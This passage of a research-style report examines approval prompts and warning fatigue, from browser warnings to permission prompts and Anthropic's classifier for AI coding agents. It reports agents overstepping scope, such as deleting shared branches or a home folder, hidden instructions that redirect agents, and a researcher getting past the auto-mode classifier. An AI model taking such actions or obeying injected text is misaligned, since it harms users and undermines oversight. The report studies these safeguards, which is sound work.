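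Several things besides the design of the warning could explain the gap between the two browsers. Firefox by default remembered that a person had accepted a site's certificate, but Chrome asked again each time. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited a trusted one nine times would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50 per cent) and nine of ten in Chrome (90 per cent). Repeated reminders in hospitals raise override rates similarly. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

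Design still seems to matter a good deal. When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

These results show that people often respond sensibly to a serious warning, but they are not a strong test of how repetition affects responses. The records don't track how each person's answers changed from one warning to the next. Copies of Chrome that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four over about five weeks. The students in the app-store experiment saw more than that in a typical day. Firefox's malware warning may have worked so well partly because most people rarely saw it.

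Technically skilled users were not always more cautious. Users of the Linux operating system, who tend to be more skilled, clicked through 34.8 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 per cent for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be more willing to take risks, or may feel patronised by warnings.

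### Dialogs that force attention

If people answer a dialog without reading it, a designer can make approval slower or harder. The dialog might disable its "accept" button for a few seconds, or require the person to type a word or drag the pointer across a line of text. These steps interrupt an automatic response, as pointing and calling is meant to do on Japanese railways.

Adding clicks alone does not seem to stop many people from bypassing a warning. Firefox's certificate warning required three clicks, but about 85 per cent of the people who reached the last step completed it. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they first see the warning and then carry it out, however many clicks it takes. They did not design their study to test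 this, and a much more demanding step might still deter people.

Changing the position of a security warning's buttons each time it appears may make people less likely to ignore it. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which participants in risky situations ignored a warning with randomly placed option buttons less often than a conventional warning. Random placement keeps people from learning to click the same spot without looking, but they can still learn to find the right button quickly and skip the text above it.

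Researchers can test whether people read a familiar dialog by changing its content without notice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did this in 2013, after having people answer a dialog many times in quick succession. Only 14 per cent immediately noticed the change, according to Vance and colleagues' summary. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed at once to about a third. A delay or gesture that still works after many repetitions should keep that proportion high. Testing it only on people who have never seen it would show little, since almost any new design attracts attention at first.

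A required action seems most likely to keep people's attention over time if they can't complete it without reading. Someone who must always type "yes" will soon do so automatically. Typing the name of the company that made the program is harder to do by reflex because the name differs between requests, but a person could still copy it without considering whether to trust the company. A delay is weaker still, because people can look at something else while they wait. Both measures also add work to every harmless request. With 20 requests a day, a five-second delay adds up to only 100 seconds, but it also holds up the person's other work 20 times.

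Among the designs considered here, warnings that change in appearance have the best evidence of lasting benefit, but that evidence covers only three weeks. The browser figures from 2013 are a poor guide to how often people click through warnings today, because Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, have had years to replace the warnings studied. The broader findings are still in use: *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites the studies of consent dialogs, Android permissions and browser warnings as reasons to doubt approval prompts for AI agents.

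An experiment with 80 volunteers suggests that even attentive people approve unsafe requests when the prompt leaves out information they need. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Twelve requests are too few to tire most people, and many of the unsafe ones looked harmless unless the person knew what had happened in earlier steps. When the screen showed the user's original instructions and the full history, the rate fell to between 24 and 33 per cent, depending on the layout. But the typical decision then took 33 to 39 seconds instead of 16, and participants found the work considerably more demanding.

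## AI coding agents that ask before each command

The students in the app-store experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day. A programmer who uses an AI coding agent may see hundreds of permission prompts in one session, each for a different action. The companies that make these agents can count users' answers, and one of them, Anthropic, has also tested how many dangerous commands people refuse.

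### What a coding agent does and why it asks

A coding agent consists mainly of a large language model, which chooses each action, and a program called a harness, which carries it out on the user's computer. As Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user starts the agent in a project folder and gives it a task, such as fixing a failing test. The model sends the harness an action, such as reading a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the task ends.

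A coding agent has built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files. It can also use the shell to run any command that a person could type. It acts with the user's privileges, so it can delete anything the user can.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed four reasons its agent, Claude Code, might do something dangerous. The agent may go beyond what the user would approve in order to finish a task, or it may misjudge how much an action will affect. Instructions hidden in a file or web page may redirect it. In principle, it could pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

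In most of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, the agent is trying to help. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent found the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

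A prompt lets the user stop such a command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also from March, the agent by default asked before every file edit and shell command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) adds that it asked before reading files outside the folder where it started. Zhong and colleagues found that two other agents, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, could edit files inside the project without asking.

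Billings wrote about management by consent with a handful of large steps per flight in mind, but a coding agent may ask before a step as small as listing the contents of a folder. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, people who saw a request's full history took 33 to 39 seconds to judge it. At that pace, judging 200 prompts in a session would take the programmer about two hours, which could easily be longer than doing the task by hand.

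### What users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August. The agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans.

As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43 per cent had one nearly as permissive, such as a rule allowing any Python program. It does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

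Some users stopped giving even nominal approval to each command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some time either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. They may well do so, but the rate, like a hospital's override rate, doesn't measure how many of the answers were wrong. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who refuses only those 10 catches every harmful request and still approves 99 per cent of the total.

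The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 per cent could reflect growing carelessness or better agents that make fewer bad requests. Standing rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove routine requests and leave a larger share of doubtful ones. Anthropic does not say whether it counted both figures in the same way.

The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users do not accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan is a draft, so rejecting one may be a normal way to ask for changes, whereas a command to run the tests has less to revise.

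### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring the catch rate requires a request known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

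The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
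| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 per cent. That catch rate is just over half a percentage point higher than the classifier's alone and 76 points higher than the testers' alone.

This assumes that people would answer the same way with a classifier as a backup. Someone who knows that software is also checking might look less carefully, as some airline crews may have done with takeoff warning systems.

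The testers were also less likely to catch a command if the classifier had missed it. They caught six of the 116 commands that it allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. Those commands were probably harder for people to spot too, much as two nurses checking a dose tend to miss the same errors.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The fall looks like approval fatigue, but most of the failure was present before fatigue had much time to develop. Even if all testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have caught only about 179 of the 1,053.

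### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier. The study does not include a list of the dangerous commands or the number of different ones Anthropic used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89 per cent could depend heavily on which ones they were.

The testers also risked little, because they were not working on their own code and a deleted file in a test environment harms nobody. Programmers protecting their own work would probably do better, although it is hard to say by how much. People likewise heeded browser warnings more often in normal use than in the laboratory. Even if programmers did three times as well as the testers, they would catch about 41 per cent, less than half the classifier's rate.

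The comparison was also uneven because the classifier's only job is to look for dangerous actions, while the testers had a coding task to finish and nobody had told them to look for danger. That makes it a fair test of how people usually encounter these prompts, but weaker evidence about people whose job is to review commands.

The decline over a session would be good evidence of fatigue if Anthropic had chosen at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, but it does not say that it did. If the timing varied for other reasons, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest, and fast clickers would probably have missed the command more often whenever it appeared.

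Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study. This is the most important missing figure, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones and been useless. Anthropic's March post reports that in a different test the classifier needlessly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, or about 40. That rate is low enough for the classifier to be usable, but Anthropic did not measure it on the same tasks as the 89 per cent.

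Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to data use, and an AI model graded how much harm each one contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier.

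Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from actual work. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

### Missing what rarely appears

People can miss a dangerous command even when they aren't tired, because they are bad at finding things that are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the trials did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

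The usual explanation, summarised in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, is that after many trials without a target, people become quick to answer "absent" and need stronger evidence to answer "present". They then notice only the most obvious or typical targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, so expertise doesn't remove it.

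A permission prompt creates similar conditions. If one command in several hundred is dangerous, a user who assumes the next one is harmless will nearly always be right. The testers who had used such tools before may have brought that assumption with them, which would help explain why they did badly from the start.

Rarity can't explain the whole result, though. Wolfe's participants still found 70 per cent of the rarest targets, while the testers caught 13.6 per cent. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, as did the students in the app-store experiment, who refused most of the risky apps at first. The testers had to realise that a prompt might be dangerous as well as recognise the danger.

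Having something at stake probably helps. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards could improve the detection of rare targets, but that the target's frequency had a stronger effect. This is another reason to expect programmers to do somewhat better on their own projects than the testers did, but not to expect them to do well.

Attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If that applies to permission prompts, a long run of harmless ones could make people more likely to miss a harmful one, both because they expect the next prompt to be harmless and because they have had time to start thinking about something else.

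The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Since slowing people down didn't help, dialogs that merely make people wait before they can click "accept" may not help either.

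### Prompts that do not show the effect

Users can read every prompt and still approve a harmful command if they can't tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

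A Codex user asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a long line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. Many programmers could work out what it did, but not at a glance. Short commands can be just as hard to assess. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends entirely on the script's contents, which the prompt does not display.

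A small mistake can also have a large effect. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" on its own stands for that folder in the shell. A user might have approved the command, thinking it would delete only one oddly named file. This resembles the conflicts that pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were most likely to miss, in which the automation did more than they expected.

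*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and suggests that prompts showing only the raw command on one line are the most common type in current products. In the survey, these prompts gave users less information than designs that displayed proposed edits or a whole plan.

Public reports can't show how often approval fails. People are more likely to post about a lost home folder than about a bad command they refused, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. The 80 cases with automatic approval can't show careless reading either, because those users had no prompts to read. Zhong and colleagues say that users accepted the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports do show that when damage happens it is often serious. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the users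 could not fully recover what they had lost.

As an alternative, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user reviews the changed files instead of predicting what a command will do, and prompts appear mainly for actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded about as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The tests did not measure whether people catch more mistakes when they review all the changes at the end. A long list of changed files could also be tedious to read.

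### What developers say about their own checking

Two independent surveys from late 2026 asked programmers how they handle coding agents' requests for permission. In one, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default.

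Interviewees gave some of the reasons. One person who read every request called it exhausting. Another said that checking defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

About three-quarters of respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided the prompt makes the risk visible.

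Nearly half of these practitioners said they read carefully, yet Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven. Both figures could be accurate, because they come from different people and reading carefully does not guarantee understanding. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of the practitioners have become less careful. These volunteers may also have had stronger views about permissions than most programmers.

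Salerno and colleagues conclude that software which learns from past answers could turn nominal approval into a permanent rule. If someone has approved the same kind of request 20 times, the software might treat this as a preference and stop asking, even though some of those approvals may have come from habit or deadline pressure rather than a considered decision.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 83 per cent said that agents had reduced their workload. But 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as reviewing code they had not written, as very or extremely demanding, and half of the sample reported both. For these developers, agents seem to have reduced the total amount of work but left them with work that demanded more of their attention.

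Reported workload does not measure time taken. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. That study used tools from early 2025, and today's agents are much more capable, so the size of the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason for caution about the 83 per cent figure.

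In the same survey, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers reviewing code can examine a finished text, but to judge a permission prompt they have to predict an effect that may never appear in the code.

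Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may also see more problems, so the finding does not show that learning about risks makes people careless.

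Wu and colleagues do not count approving without close review as a mistake, because it can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low in risk. But 21 per cent often approved without looking closely even when the action involved sensitive files and passwords.

### Automated review as the default

Anthropic introduced its classifier in March 2026 as an optional setting called auto mode, which lets Claude Code read files and make edits within the project without further checks. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. A fast first stage flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence it to approve an action.

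When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which makes this management by exception for most actions.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode that reviews actions automatically.

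The change removes much of the checking. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode also submit about 25 per cent more batches of code changes, though keen users may have been more productive anyway. Someone still has to review those changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, understanding and reviewing code written by someone else was the task that most developers found demanding.

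In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example from an earlier approval of something similar. Careless approvals could therefore cause errors in the classifier that is meant to replace manual approval.

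*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on much harder tasks, written to leave the permitted scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the unsafe actions. Some of those never reached the classifier, but it missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say that this does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because ordinary work contains fewer such cases. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. The result shows that a catch rate of 89 per cent for clearly dangerous commands is a poor guide to the rate for ambiguous ones. Nobody has published a human catch rate for the same tasks.

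Anthropic says that auto mode reduces risk for most users but does not eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers do, including an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. He chooses to get prompts when he expects them to matter, so he is probably better placed to read them than someone who gets them all day.

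Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, has objected to relying on the classifier. In March, Willison (2026) said he would rather run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections they can use. A sandbox applies fixed rules, whereas a classifier's judgement may be wrong.

In August, Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he was more worried about hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company to test such attacks, and none of the 720 attempts against its latest models in auto mode succeeded. The test is stronger evidence about the models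 than about auto mode's classifier, because the same models also resisted nearly all of the attempts without auto mode.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on whether a person or a classifier makes the right decision.

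## How often a system should ask

The best number of approval requests depends on how likely a change is to do harm, how severe the harm would be, and how well and how quickly people check. A programmer who answers 200 prompts a day but catches only one dangerous command in seven gets little protection for the effort. Removing all the prompts would save that effort but leave the programmer with no protection.

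### Two comparisons

Human approval saves work over manual control when checking a change and resuming the interrupted task take less time than making the change. A 45-second check halves the work of a change that takes 90 seconds by hand, but more than doubles the work of one that takes 20 seconds.

Consent also has to be better than letting the system act without asking. Suppose a change has a probability p of being harmful, and a harmful change causes a loss L. If the system simply acts, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person pays the cost c of the checking task every time, including the interruption. The person refuses a share d of harmful changes (the catch rate), so an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L remains. The person also wrongly refuses a share f of the good changes, and each of those refusals loses G, such as the time needed to do the job another way. Asking gives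 the lower total when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

The left side is the average harm that a request prevents, and the right side is the burden the request imposes. Both must be in the same unit, such as hours or money. Because d multiplies the whole left side, a request that people always approve prevents no harm, however severe that harm could be.

### An invented day's work

Suppose a system proposes 200 changes a day, one of which is harmful and would take 10 hours to repair. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume people never refuse a good change (f = 0).

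Making the changes by hand takes 90 seconds each, or 5 hours in total. Careful approval takes 45 seconds each, or 2.5 hours. If it catches 90 per cent of harmful changes, it prevents 9 hours of damage on an average day, a net gain of 6.5 hours over no check. Reflex approval takes 17 seconds each, including the interruption, or 57 minutes. If it catches 10 per cent of harmful changes, it prevents one hour of damage, a net gain of about three minutes.

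Now suppose software can rank the changes by risk, and the 20 riskiest include the harmful one 80 per cent of the time. Checking those 20 carefully takes 15 minutes and prevents 7.2 hours of damage (0.8 × 0.9 × 10), for a net gain of 6.95 hours.

| Arrangement | Hours of work | Expected hours of damage | Total | Gain over no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All 200 by hand | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
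| Careful approval of all 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Reflex approval of all 200 | 0.94 | 9 | 9.94 | 0.06 |
| Careful approval of the 20 riskiest | 0.25 | 2.8 | 3.05 | 6.95 |

Reflex approval takes less than a fifth as long as manual work but costs almost twice as much in total, assuming that a person working by hand never makes the harmful change.

Asking about only 20 changes is better because checking the other 180 takes more time than it saves on average. Together they have a 20 per cent chance of including the harmful change, or about 1 in 900 each. Checking one takes 45 seconds and prevents an average of 36 seconds of damage. With these figures, a request saves time on average only if the change has more than a 1 in 720 chance of being harmful.

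The advantage over checking everything is only 27 minutes, though, and it depends on the ranking. If the 20 changes ranked riskiest included the harmful one less than 75 per cent of the time, careful approval of all 200 would be better.

### When more requests lower the catch rate

The calculation so far assumes that the person catches 90 per cent of harmful changes whether there are 20 requests or 200. That is optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than early in a session. If the catch rate is instead 90 per cent at 20 requests a day and falls by 0.2 percentage points with each further request, it reaches 54 per cent at 200, and asking about all 200 changes gains 2.9 hours instead of 6.5. The ranking can then be much less accurate, because asking about only 20 changes is better as long as they include the harmful one more than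 35 per cent of the time.

Under this assumption, each request also makes the others less effective. A twenty-first request takes 45 seconds to check and adds about 58 seconds of expected damage by lowering the catch rate for the first 20. It has to prevent 103 seconds of damage to be worth making, so the break-even chance of harm rises from 1 in 720 to about 1 in 315. A designer who judges each prompt separately will miss this added damage, so the makers of ten programs could each find their own prompt worthwhile and together produce too many.

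Each check may also become more disruptive as the number of requests rises, because frequent requests take time from other work. This happened to drone operators who had to replan rapidly.

Software that decides when to alert a person has the same problem. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses the software and the person together using signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells real signals from noise. Designers usually set the alert threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the software alone. The paper finds that performance depends heavily on how the person responds to the alerts, and that the usual threshold does not give the best results for the two together.

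Asking less often might also improve checking, because harmful changes would make up a larger share of the requests. If the system asks only about the 20 riskiest changes, about one request in 25 is harmful instead of one in 200, and people are better at finding things they see more often.

### Better prompts that take longer

In one experiment with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues measured decision time, unsafe approvals and refusals of safe requests, so their results can be used directly in the formula. The last column below applies them to the invented workload, where one change in 200 is harmful and causes a loss of 10 hours. The calculation includes an assumed 90 seconds to make each wrongly refused change by hand, but not the time needed to resume other work.

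| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Net gain per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 16.3 s | 45.0% | 8.3% | 57 s |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 56.7% | 10.0% | 70 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 67.5% | 12.5% | 72 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 75.8% | 14.2% | 91 s |

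The slower prompts are worth the extra time because so much is at stake. If the harmful change wasted between about three and four hours, the short description would be best, because the slower prompts would no longer prevent enough extra damage to justify the longer reading time. Below about three hours, none of the four prompts would be worth showing.

Wrong refusals matter because people review so many good changes. A person who wrongly refused 14.2 per cent of them would turn down about 28 good changes a day. People who saw more information refused more of both good and bad changes, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution rather than better judgement.

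Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who expect one in 200 to be unsafe would probably refuse fewer. The difference between the last two prompts is also uncertain. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that organising the facts by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

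### Quantities that are hard to know

A designer can fairly easily measure how long a check takes, excluding the interruption. The probability of harm is harder to estimate because harm is rare. After 200 changes with no harm, a designer using a common statistical rule can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, a limit more than ten times the break-even rate of 1 in 720. The designer would need more than 2,000 harmless changes of the same kind to show that the rate is below 1 in 720.

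Even someone who has seen many incidents can misjudge the average loss. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful changes each cause a loss of one hour and the other causes a loss of 901 hours. The average loss is 10 hours, but a person who has seen 20 incidents will most likely have seen only one-hour losses, and will conclude that the average is one hour.

To measure the catch rate, a designer usually has to plant bad requests, as Anthropic did. Wrong refusals are also hard to count, because nobody learns what a refused change would have done.

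Careless approvals can also make the probability of harm look lower than it is, if software counts every approved change as a success.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A system that is unsure about a change can ask about it or leave it alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when a system should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as a person opened it and helped them schedule meetings. It used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the person wanted to use the calendar.

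A system can act, ask or do nothing, and the value of each option depends on whether the person wants the help. The system should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the option's two possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the person wants the help and 0 if they don't, and that doing nothing is worth 0 if they want it and 1 if they don't. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases, because it leads to the right result but bothers the person. The system should then do nothing when the probability that the person wants the help is below 20 per cent, ask when it is between 20 and 80 per cent, and act when it is above 80 per cent.

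These thresholds depend on the person's situation. If someone is concentrating and a question is worth 0.6, the system should ask only when the probability that they want the action is between 40 and 60 per cent. If a question is worth less than 0.5, it should never ask. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, so the system should be more certain before acting. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the system can act on a lower probability.

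LookOut also tried to ask at a good moment. Horvitz measured how long people spent reading a message before they used the calendar, and found that they spent more time on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before offering help, and withdrew any question that went unanswered for a while. Users could also set the two thresholds directly instead of putting a value on each outcome.

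In the example of 200 daily changes, when the system does nothing, the person makes the change by hand. This is the best way to handle the 20 riskiest changes. Making them by hand takes 30 minutes, 15 more than approving them, but avoids the 10 per cent of harmful changes that careful approval misses. The net gain is 7.5 hours, compared with 6.95 hours for approval. This assumes that people never make the harmful changes themselves. If they would make them one time in ten, approval is better by 15 minutes.

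### Choosing who checks

Software can also do the checking. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected value of using each, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the benefit or harm that follows from right and wrong decisions.

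Suppose a person catches 70 per cent of harmful changes and refuses 2 per cent of good ones, while software catches 90 per cent and refuses 10 per cent. If one change in 200 is harmful and each one missed wastes 10 hours, the software's higher catch rate saves another 36 seconds per change on average. If each wrongly refused change wastes 90 seconds, the software's extra refusals take up 7 seconds per change, so the software is the better checker. If each wastes ten minutes, the extra refusals take up 48 seconds per change, and the person is better unless they also need 45 seconds to check each change.

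Nobody can yet do this calculation for Anthropic's classifier and its human testers, because the figures for wrong refusals are missing.

### When approval comes too late

Some changes lose their value while a person decides whether to approve them. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an engine failure as an airliner accelerates for takeoff. If the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which depends on factors such as its weight and the length of the runway, the pilot should stop. Above V1, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to brake or throttle back.

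At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 150 metres in two seconds. If a computer proposed stopping and waited for consent, the aircraft might run off the end of the runway even if the pilot agreed. The formula therefore needs another term on the right side for the value that a good change loses through delay.

Inagaki's probability model of the decision allows for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate, and for the different consequences of wrong and late decisions. Pilots may hesitate because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. In the model, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation. Inagaki concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated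 nor always left to the pilot.

A clearer display can save some time. Pilots have to interpret an "Engine failure" message during takeoff because it means they should stop before V1, the decision speed, but continue after it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. However, in an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between the person and the computer.

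Consent also did poorly when Inagaki, Furukawa and Niwa ran a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power plant. They compared asking for approval, allowing a limited time to veto, and acting first and telling the operator afterwards. The veto arrangement had the shortest expected completion time, and acting first produced the lowest mental workload. The simulation used a model of the operators' work, so it can't show how real operators would have behaved.

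In the Cali accident, a computer could reasonably have acted without asking the pilots. When the ground warning sounded, they applied full power to climb but left the speed brakes extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. A pilot would probably never want full power and speed brakes together, so the risk of a wrong retraction was small, and the crew had no time to answer a question.

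### When an AI agent should pause

An agent working through a long task can also ask the user to confirm its progress. If it has made a mistake, the main loss is often the time needed to redo the later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines when such an agent should pause.

The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing images. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result, but checking every step did not appeal to participants either. One said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself." When the result looked wrong, people usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

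In one model, each step has a chance of success, and one error spoils everything after it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of a 12-step task. It has to redo 11 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only three if the user checks after step 4. However, each check takes time, and a check that finds no error saves no work.

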